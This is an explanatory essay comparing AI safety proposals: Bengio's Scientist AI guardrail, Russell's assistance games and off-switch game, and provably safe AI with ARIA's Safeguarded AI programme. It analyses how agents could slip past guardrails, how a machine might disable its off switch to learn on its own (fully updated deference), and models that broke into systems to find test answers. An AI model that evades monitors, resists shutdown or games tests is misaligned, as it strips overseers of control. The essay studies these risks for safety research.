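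Suppose a hospital wants to cut its waiting list by a third before March. Opening the operating rooms on Saturdays has a 70% chance of success and almost no risk of harm. Discharging patients earlier has a 95% chance of success but a 10% chance of seriously harming someone. If success and harm are independent, early discharge has a 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, chance of succeeding without serious harm, compared with about 70% for Saturday surgery. An agent that chose the plan with the higher score would therefore discharge patients early, so it needs a guardrail that sets a separate limit on the risk of harm, however well a plan scores.

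Bengio says developers could teach such a system practical skills from records of what happened when a human or an AI took some action. The system could also choose experiments by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, and the guardrail would rule out harmful ones. That would partly answer the objection that a pure predictor can't learn causes by experimenting, but only by turning the predictor into an agent.

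### The two uses compared

| | Guardrail on someone else's agent | Core of a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes actions | A separately trained model, which may have unwanted goals | Software that questions the Predictor, or a policy trained within the same network |
| What the Predictor estimates | The chance that an action causes harm | The chance of harm and the chance of reaching the goal |
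| What carries over from the published argument | The case that the Predictor has no hidden agenda, if its training meets the paper's conditions | The same case for an unmodified Predictor, but no published proof for the whole agent |
| Main technical weakness | The other agent may learn to get around it | A search for good plans may select the Predictor's errors |
| Scale | Less computing power, according to Bengio, because predicting harm is a narrower job | About as much as a state-of-the-art model |

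The guardrail is the more modest proposal and the easier to defend. Companies already use AI monitors, but Bengio objects that small ones can be outwitted and large ones are themselves agents that may not be honest. An independent Predictor could improve on both. But the 2026 paper does not cover queries designed to fool the Predictor, which an agent trying to get past a guardrail might produce. The safety bound also does not address the other agent's goals.

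Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics gives the same kind of guarantee for the new agent, as long as developers modify the training. In their paper, published three months later, Bengio and his colleagues left safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work. LawZero does not appear to have published such a safety case since, so the claim rests on Bengio's description.

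Two of the paper's assumptions are harder to meet once the system acts. The Predictor can stay silent when its guardrail blocks an answer, but an agent needs a safe default action, and there may not be one. For instance, stopping halfway through rescheduling 500 operations could do more harm than finishing.

The other assumption concerns the definition of harm. Bengio and his coauthors say that a definition able to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one that good, because in their paper the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis. An agent would put much more pressure on the definition, because it would look for the most effective actions the definition fails to exclude.

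### How a search selects errors

In the hospital example, suppose the software generates a thousand harmless plans and a million harmful ones, some of which quietly remove patients from the list when they miss a phone call. If the guardrail passes every harmless plan and one in 100,000 harmful ones, about ten harmful plans get through along with the thousand harmless ones.

If the software picked one of these at random, the chance of a harmful plan would be about 1%. But it picks the plan most likely to shorten the list. Harmless plans are limited by how fast the surgeons can work, while striking people off the list almost always works. If the best harmless plan scores 80% and any of the ten harmful ones scores 95%, the software is certain to choose a harmful plan. Mistakes in the success scores make this worse, because the plan with the highest score is often one that the Predictor has overrated.

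Improving the guardrail helps only if its error rate falls faster than the search grows. If the error rate is one in a million and errors are independent, there is still about a 63% chance that at least one of the million harmful plans passes. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

This weakens the argument for the safety bound, which depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. A search can find and act on scattered, honest errors, so the result can be dangerous even if the Predictor has no hidden agenda. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

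Bengio recognizes a version of the problem, in which a separately trained agent learns from the guardrail's past rejections how to get around it, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. He calls the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes that developers control both sides by training the policy and the guardrail together in one network, and that they avoid pushing the policy toward actions where the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and the guardrail would reject any action for which that reliability was low.

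Suppose the guardrail blocks any plan whose chance of harm might plausibly exceed 1%. It would block a strange new plan with an estimated risk of 0.2% if the plausible range ran up to 5%. But if this rule caught nine of the ten harmful plans, the search could still choose the tenth. Designers can also have the agent search fewer plans. With a hundred harmful candidates instead of a million, and the original error rate, the chance that any gets through is about one in a thousand. But the agent would also find fewer good ideas, and a competitor may not accept that limit.

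Errors that the network makes confidently are the hardest to handle. If it had learned from hospital records that removing patients is routine housekeeping, both its estimate of harm and its confidence in that estimate would be wrong. Because the agent and its guardrail share one network, the agent has no private knowledge it could use to get past the guardrail, but its search can still land on an error that no part of the system recognizes. Bengio says the guarantee does not depend on the confidence estimates, because training penalizes departures from the Bayesian posterior. That may be right, but nobody can check it for agents until LawZero publishes the argument. For now, these precautions make a cautious agent with a narrow search look promising, but they don't settle whether a very powerful agent would be safe.

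### A model, a product or a use

*Beyond AGI*, a United Nations University blog post about Scientist AI, recommends that governments require "non-agentic architectures" in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance. The hospital's system might satisfy that rule, because its Predictor has no goals and the part that picks plans is ordinary software.

"Non-agentic" can describe how developers trained a model, and in that sense it stays true whatever customers do later. It can also describe a product. Karnofsky specified that by Google Maps he meant the whole product, including the map on the screen. The same route planner could be a tool in a phone and part of an agent in a self-driving car. Even a product that only answers questions could become part of an agent if a customer's software sent it a million questions and carried out the best plan.

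Bengio's design also blurs the boundary between agents and non-agents. He calls its guardrail "a kind of agentic thing" because it makes decisions and has a single goal, avoiding dangerous actions. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account it depends partly on the range of actions available to the model, which depends on what people connect to it.

The label is therefore accurate for the Predictor itself, but the danger depends on how people use it. A rule that exempted non-agentic models would also exempt agents built from them, unless it applied to the whole system, including any software that turns the model's answers into actions. Regulators would then have to know what customers had connected to the model, which even the developer may not know.

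## Would an assistant unsure of what we want let us switch it off?

Stuart Russell, who also supports binding limits on AI, accepts that people will want agents and proposes to change what those agents aim for. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he blames the field's standard approach of giving a machine a fixed objective, since nobody can write down everything that people care about. He would replace it with three principles:

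1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

The uncertainty is supposed to keep the machine under human control. When someone reaches for the off switch, a machine that is unsure of its objective can treat this as evidence that it is about to do something the person doesn't want, while a machine that is sure of its objective learns nothing. Russell calls machines built on these principles "provably beneficial".

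### The assistance game

Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical model called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a machine, that act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and has to infer the rest from what the human does.

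The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother blocks the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed objective would keep trying to leave. A robot playing an assistance game would conclude that she probably doesn't want the children in the park today and stay at home.

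The robot's reward depends on what she wants, so it learns from her behavior and can gain by asking questions, and she can gain by acting in ways that make her wishes clear. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that an assistance game also removes the incentive to flatter or fool human raters. In such a game, approval is only evidence about the reward, and bad work earns a low reward even if the person likes it.

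### Why a machine might keep its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when such a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering one action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let being switched off be worth 0. The person knows U, but the machine knows only the probabilities. Acting at once is worth the average value, E[U], so the best the machine can do without the person is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, a perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), and the gain from deferring is

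E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain can't be negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as what the machine would get by acting or by switching itself off. If the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad, the gain is greater than zero. The machine keeps its switch because the person's decision gives it information about U. It would have no reason to keep a switch that tripped at random, since that would give it no such information.

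Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. A perfect judge would stop every bad action, so waiting for one is worth 7. A judge who errs a fifth of the time allows only 80% of the good actions and lets through 20% of the bad ones, which makes waiting worth 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4. That is still much better than acting alone. The figures change if the machine is 95% sure that the action is good:

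| The machine's choice | 70% sure the action is good | 95% sure the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 7 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 4.4 | 7.4 |

When the machine is 95% sure that its action is good, it does better by ignoring the erring judge. By waiting, it would gain 0.8 on average from bad actions being stopped, but lose 1.9 from good actions being wrongly stopped. With this judge, the machine stops deferring once it is about 89% sure. A machine that is 95% sure will defer only if the judge errs at most about 9.5% of the time.

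A machine is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't stop because the child pressed a button. They also assume that adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the machine more reason to defer in those cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers their assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and works out what the machine would choose for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

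Designers could make a machine more deferential by making it less sure of what people want than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. The best policy in their model is to give the machine exactly as much uncertainty as the evidence supports, which requires designers to get its probabilities right.

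### What happens if the designers make a mistake

Ryan Carey, in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported, asked what happens when programmers make mistakes. Suppose the action is again worth +10 or −20, but a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the −20 as +20. The machine now expects 13 from acting. It still doesn't know whether the action is worth 10 or 20, but it no longer considers the possibility that the action is bad. If someone reaches for the switch, the machine can only conclude that the person is making a mistake.

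*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a similar game in which the machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The most people can gain from the game is 2, so they are better off not playing. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

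Programmers could instead make the machine obey the switch without weighing the order against anything else. That raises the average result to 0.9, as long as the machine can't avoid situations in which someone could press the switch. A faulty machine will avoid those situations if it can. Carey tried rewarding the machine for shutting down, but a large reward made even a machine with no faults shut down when it should have kept working. When the reward exactly made up for what the machine lost by shutting down, trivial matters decided the outcome. The machine kept the switch if avoiding it took slightly more effort than leaving it alone, and got rid of it if the parts had some other small use.

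Carey argues that people want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake, so the switch shouldn't depend on their having made none. Carey proposed a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system were faulty, and thought it feasible to describe one within the assistance-game framework. The machine would also need a reason to leave the module alone.

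Two later papers rely less than Russell does on the machine working out for itself that it should stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a machine's goals so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh deferring to people and keeping the switch available. The paper proves that such a machine defers when there is only one decision to make. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats shutdown as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task.

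A mistake about how people behave can be as damaging as a mistake about what they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts 70% sure that the person wants the other shape, and it assumes people place blocks as if they were working alone.

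If the person puts a block at the side, the robot becomes only 46% sure of the right shape, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong one. If the person puts a block on top, the robot adds one at the side and also completes the wrong shape. The person has no move that would correct the robot, even though it had considered the right shape from the start. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves does better, because it reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by putting a block on top. It therefore concludes from a block at the side that the person wants the right shape.

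### When the machine knows more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code that might do it. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

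If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. That average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So the best assistant sometimes acts without consulting the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals. Garber and colleagues, who again include Russell, also found cases where giving the person more information made the assistant defer less.

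They proved that a machine can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. A superintelligence would know more than people about almost everything except, at first, what they want, so it would have a reason to defer only until it knew that as well as they did.

MIRI's best-known objection, the problem of fully updated deference, is about how the advantage could disappear. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on a website that hosted much of MIRI's writing, points out that the machine can instead avoid being switched off, find out what people want, and then act on what it has learned.

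In the worked example, suppose the machine is 70% sure that its action is good and faces the judge who errs a fifth of the time. Waiting is worth 4.4. If the machine could instead disable its switch, study the person's emails and past choices, and then judge the action correctly 95% of the time, that would be worth about 6.4, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded this possibility in their conclusion, calling it an important limitation that the person pressing the switch is the machine's only source of information in their model.

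If the machine can predict that it will later know enough to do without people, it has a reason to resist being switched off even before it finishes learning what they want. Designers can't solve this by making human preferences impossible to learn from behavior, because the machine defers only if it believes that what people do reflects what they want, and then it can also learn by watching them.

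### Russell's replies

If the machine learns people's preferences correctly, losing the ability to switch it off may not matter much, because it will do what they want. The danger is a machine that learns the wrong preferences and no longer expects to learn anything from being corrected. People's behavior is easy to misread. Scott Alexander wrote and rewrote his Astral Codex Ten post on the subject several times while cursing the keyboard, and he asks whether that reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. Someone has to give the machine rules for interpreting such behavior, and the machine won't correct an error in those rules if they lead it to conclude that it already understands what people want.

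Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in comments that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell replied that a machine could become certain of terrible preferences only if its designers had given the true ones a probability of zero, which they should never do. He also said that a machine with preferences 0.1% off would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve by themselves. That follows from how he defines the 0.1%, but a machine that predicted 99.9% of people's choices correctly could still be badly wrong about the unfamiliar situations that a superintelligence could create.

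Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop deferring to people, even if it is still uncertain what they want, once it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting. He thinks any learning rule that people now know how to write down would leave it far from human values at that point. A machine built with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off.

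Russell also argued that the off-switch theorem applies to the machine's plan to keep watching. Unless the plan is sure to be harmless, he argued, the machine should announce it and let people decide. His argument holds if people judge perfectly, but if they make mistakes, the machine again compares waiting with acting, and may decide that it would learn more by not asking.

Russell's most persuasive reply is that learning preferences is easier than listing them. He compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method that provably works is progress even before anyone has the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that this helps in building a machine with the right goals, but said it doesn't help keep the machine correctable if the method is wrong. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not value learning, and that even one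 that did might not learn people's actual preferences.

A machine's uncertainty about what people want gives them some protection while it can still learn more from them than it could find out by itself. After that, their safety depends on whether it has correctly learned what they want, and the off switch is no longer a separate safeguard.

### From Minecraft to language models

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid measuring 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each mistake.

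An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning learned to do almost nothing, because most of its moves were wrong at the start of training. Even the best version built only about 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped a little, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search program uses those estimates to try out possible moves before the assistant chooses one. An assistant trained this way built 27% of the house in the same test.

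The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tested eight models of human behavior. Models that assumed people choose nearly the best move each time predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best results came from a model that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning. These results are encouraging, but they also confirm that an assistance game depends heavily on an accurate model of people.

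The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained, more like today's language models, to imitate recorded or simulated builders. With a simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's building moves from 245 to 179. The other two built about 3% or less and saved four or five moves. In a separate test, 16 people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the better of the two imitators and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections, since when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones.

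Russell had told Yudkowsky that future systems might combine neural networks with more programmable methods such as search, and AssistanceZero does this. Yudkowsky answered that such methods work when programmers fully understand the environment and can define the goal exactly, which is true of a grid of blocks. During training, a program had the plan of every house and could score each move against it, but nobody has a comparable plan of what a person wants from life.

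The 2025 paper only suggested applying the method to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in that direction with a system called REVOIR. It has a language model list what a user might mean, and estimates whether asking a question would improve the result enough to justify the trouble of answering it. On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

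Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, so better reasoning alone doesn't seem to produce the caution Russell wants. But REVOIR is a procedure that runs on top of an existing language model and doesn't change how developers train it, so the model keeps whatever goals it picked up in training.

### What "provably beneficial" would have to mean

To justify the phrase, someone would have to prove that a particular machine's actions will be good for people. The off-switch theorem proves much less, because it assumes a machine that is already trying to satisfy a person's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem. A full proof would have to show that training produces such a machine, that its initial beliefs don't rule out people's true preferences, and that it understands human mistakes well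 enough to learn those preferences from behavior. The proof would also have to cover many decisions and many people who want different things. Even then, it would hold only relative to some model of the world.

The proof would also have to apply to a machine that takes shortcuts, because solving assistance games exactly generally takes too much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, presents the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that the players repeat many times. If the human and the assistant both follow the methods, their average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems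 computers can solve quickly.

This is progress on the theory, but its assumptions are far from ordinary life. The assistant sees the exact reward after every round, and the human must follow a prescribed algorithm. The computing time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the method would be useless for the Minecraft game, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly in one step, but only where a single human move can reveal the goal.

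As of December 2026, no developer appears to have trained a frontier model through an assistance game. The Minecraft and REVOIR experiments measured how helpful the assistants were, but did not test whether an assistant that could disable its off switch would leave it alone.

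## Can an AI's safety be proved against a model of the world?

Bengio's and Russell's own designs depend on what an AI has learned, either about the world or about what people want. Both men also helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of designs that leave the AI's internals unchanged and let each output take effect only after a verifier has shown it to be safe. David Dalrymple was then running a research programme on this idea for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term projects.

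Dalrymple and his coauthors start from the limits of testing, which can find a fault but can't show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and his coauthors want AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

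### Proving that a pump is safe

The designs have three parts. A world model describes mathematically what could happen if the AI takes some action. A safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable. A verifier uses both to try to prove that the AI's proposed action or program will have an acceptable outcome.

Take a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller. Every hour the pump measures how much of the drug is in the patient's body, and an AI chooses the next dose. Call the amount x and the dose u, both in milligrams. Suppose patients clear between 20% and 40% of the drug in an hour. The world model is then

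amount an hour later = (1 − k)x + u, where k can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

The specification requires the amount to stay between 50 mg, below which the patient is in pain, and 100 mg, above which breathing may slow dangerously. To approve a dose, the verifier only has to check the extreme cases. A patient who clears the drug quickly must not drop below 50 mg, and one who clears it slowly must not go above 100 mg:

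0.6x + u ≥ 50 and 0.8x + u ≤ 100.

When the level is 75 mg, any dose from 5 to 40 mg passes. The AI can choose freely within that range, perhaps by considering how well the patient slept, but a dose of 45 mg would never reach the patient. At every level between 50 and 100 mg, at least one dose passes, so a pump that gives only approved doses will keep the patient in the safe range indefinitely. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the AI, so it would hold even if the AI were malicious.

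Few real systems are this simple. The verifier may only be able to show that the chance of breaking the specification is below some figure, such as one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| | World model (0–5) | Safety specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The AI's action and the current situation | A possible outcome | The action or program, the world model and the specification |
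| Gives out | What could happen next | Whether the outcome is acceptable | A proof, a limit on the risk, or a weaker assurance |
| Low grade | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 1: a panel of human judges | 1: improvised tests |
| Middle grade | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
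| Top grade | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts | 10: a firm limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The pump would get a 3 for its world model if doctors had audited it, a 3 for its specification and a 10 for its proof. A household robot would do much worse, because nobody can write down every way of harming someone at home. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, one that can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked. They would let developers mix grades within one system, for instance by using strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it. Where people can't write the world model by hand, an AI would have to learn it from data, and Bengio's Scientist AI is one proposal for doing that.

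### The claim that only proof will do

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro went further in a 2023 paper. Its subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety very likely has flaws, and that a powerful enough AI will find and exploit them.

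Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware, because attackers have broken verified software by interfering with the chips it runs on. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering, then combine these into larger systems. The two researchers would also use AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

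This reasoning is strongest in computer security, where one flaw can be enough and programmers know the rules of the system exactly. But even if nothing short of a proof would be safe, a proof may not be possible for everything people want from AI, so the "only path" might not lead to AGI at all. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is less absolute. It recommends a mix of methods, including tests, and mentions that developers might get similar guarantees by making an AI's decision rules understandable enough to verify directly.

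### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the patient at 75 mg receives an approved dose of 40 mg and then has kidney failure, which reduces clearance to 5% an hour. An hour later, the patient has about 111 mg of the drug in their body, which is over the limit. The proof is still correct, but the world model it relied on left out kidney failure.

In general, let δ be the proved limit on the risk when the model is right, q the chance that the model leaves out something important, and h the chance of harm if it does. The total risk is at most

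(1 − q)δ + qh.

If δ is one in a million, q is 1% and h is 10%, the total is about one in a thousand, or a thousand times the figure on the certificate. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a proof that reduced δ to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference. To get the total down to two in a million, the designers would have to be 99.999% sure that they had left nothing important out of the model, which they cannot prove.

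The 10% could also be too low. An AI that searches for the most effective plan the verifier will accept may choose exactly the plans that the model gets wrong, as with the hospital plans that got past Bengio's guardrail. If it always chose such plans, the total risk would be 1%.

The chance of a modelling error also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system with a proof of safety will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly doses and an ε of one in 100,000, that minimum is about 92% over a year and 99.93% over three days. The actual probability can be higher, since not every modelling error hurts someone. Because the guarantee weakens over time, the paper suggests approving a system for a short period and then requiring it to pass again.

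It also recommends monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup when events differ from the model's predictions. If the pump had given 20 mg, the model would have predicted between 65 and 80 mg an hour later. The patient with kidney failure would have had about 91 mg, so the monitor would have detected the problem before the drug reached the limit. With the 40 mg dose, the hourly reading would have come too late. The backup must also be safe, and it is unsafe to stop some drugs suddenly.

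### The critics and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million programmers use, and he likes formal verification, the practice of proving that a system meets a specification. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that its supporters claim too much for it in AI. Even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro answers that nobody has to verify the network, because the AI would have to supply a proof with each solution. A "gatekeeper", a simple program between the AI and the world, would check the proof. This is a good answer when the output is a dose, a design or a piece of software.

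Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed specific threats and examined each one. Another critic, Andrew Dickson, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

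Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs ARIA's programme, replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down. Writing them down doesn't make them true, but it lets experts check them. A kidney specialist who read the pump's world model would immediately question the 20% minimum.

Both critics consider biology far too complicated to model this way. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that make DNA and provably can't make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that it would mean simulating a virus in an entire human body of about 36 trillion cells, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

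Omohundro says the proposal was more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That sounds achievable, though it leaves biologists to decide which sequences are safe. The critics had some reason to expect more, because one example in the 2024 paper describes an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit.

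Ammann defends a version of the more ambitious idea. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pairing lets the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover sequences that do harm in other ways, such as by producing a toxin. She accepts that her wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities.

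Her example depends on the general point that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as the truth lies within the range it allows. This also answers Dickson's complaint that nobody could collect enough data about a human body to start such a simulation. The pump's designers could cover kidney failure by letting k go as low as 0.05, which would modestly reduce the largest approved dose at 75 mg, from 40 to about 29 mg.

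The range can also become too wide to be useful. If a patient might clear anything from none of the drug to 90% of it, no dose would pass at 100 mg. A patient who cleared 90% would need at least 40 mg, while one who cleared none could not safely have any. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models of complicated systems that allow for enough uncertainty to be true but are still precise enough to prove anything worthwhile.

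People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole set of ways that people might behave, without predicting which they will choose. This could work for pedestrians near a self-driving car, whose speed is limited. A chatbot that is good at persuasion might get people to do almost anything, so the set would be too large. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

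Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about well-understood, closed systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't provide a method for making a general-purpose AI safe.

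Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A hidden change to a circuit board would make the proof irrelevant, and a customer using an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. He thinks such proofs would require continual physical inspections. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests that cryptography and more secure hardware supply chains could help.

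### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees of even simple software properties were very expensive because they required highly specialized human work. That cost is falling quickly now that AI systems can write computer-checkable proofs of research-level mathematics. Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the program that checks it can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

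AI can also look for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For a power grid, a certificate might be a quantity, similar to energy, that always decreases as the grid settles after a disturbance. If such a quantity exists, the grid is stable. Nobody could find one by hand for a grid run by a neural network, but Ammann expects that AI could by training a second network. A small trusted program would then check the result.

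Proof checkers may also be harder to cheat than ordinary tests. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said an AI can exploit gaps between test cases, whereas a proof must cover every case. This matters for models like OpenAI's, which broke into other systems to find a test's answers.

Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models and specifications, and that second point still stands. Ammann writes that as proving gets easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. In the earlier calculation, a perfect proof would lower the total risk only from 0.100099% to 0.1%.

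A faster prover can make a careless specification more dangerous. If the hospital had specified only the upper limit of 100 mg, the easiest pump to prove safe would be one that never delivered painkiller. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two possible specifications disagree. That should catch many mistakes, but a person would still have to decide which specification is right.

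### What ARIA has built

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that the idea could work in practice. ARIA (2024) announced in August that Bengio would be the programme's scientific director. ARIA originally aimed to build an AI gatekeeper that would improve on the performance and reliability of existing operations in safety-critical fields. It hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

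The programme still has its £59 million budget, but its aims have changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper, because it expected frontier models to gain the same abilities anyway. It put the money into software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and developers were making risky systems openly available. Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead.

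Its main application is now cybersecurity, where the evidence is best. A decade ago, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Verifying software took so much work that it was hard to extend to larger systems, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can change that. It is offering teams £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software with computer-checked proofs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and outside experts will attack each system they produce. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the agency has yet to announce the winners of an earlier call.

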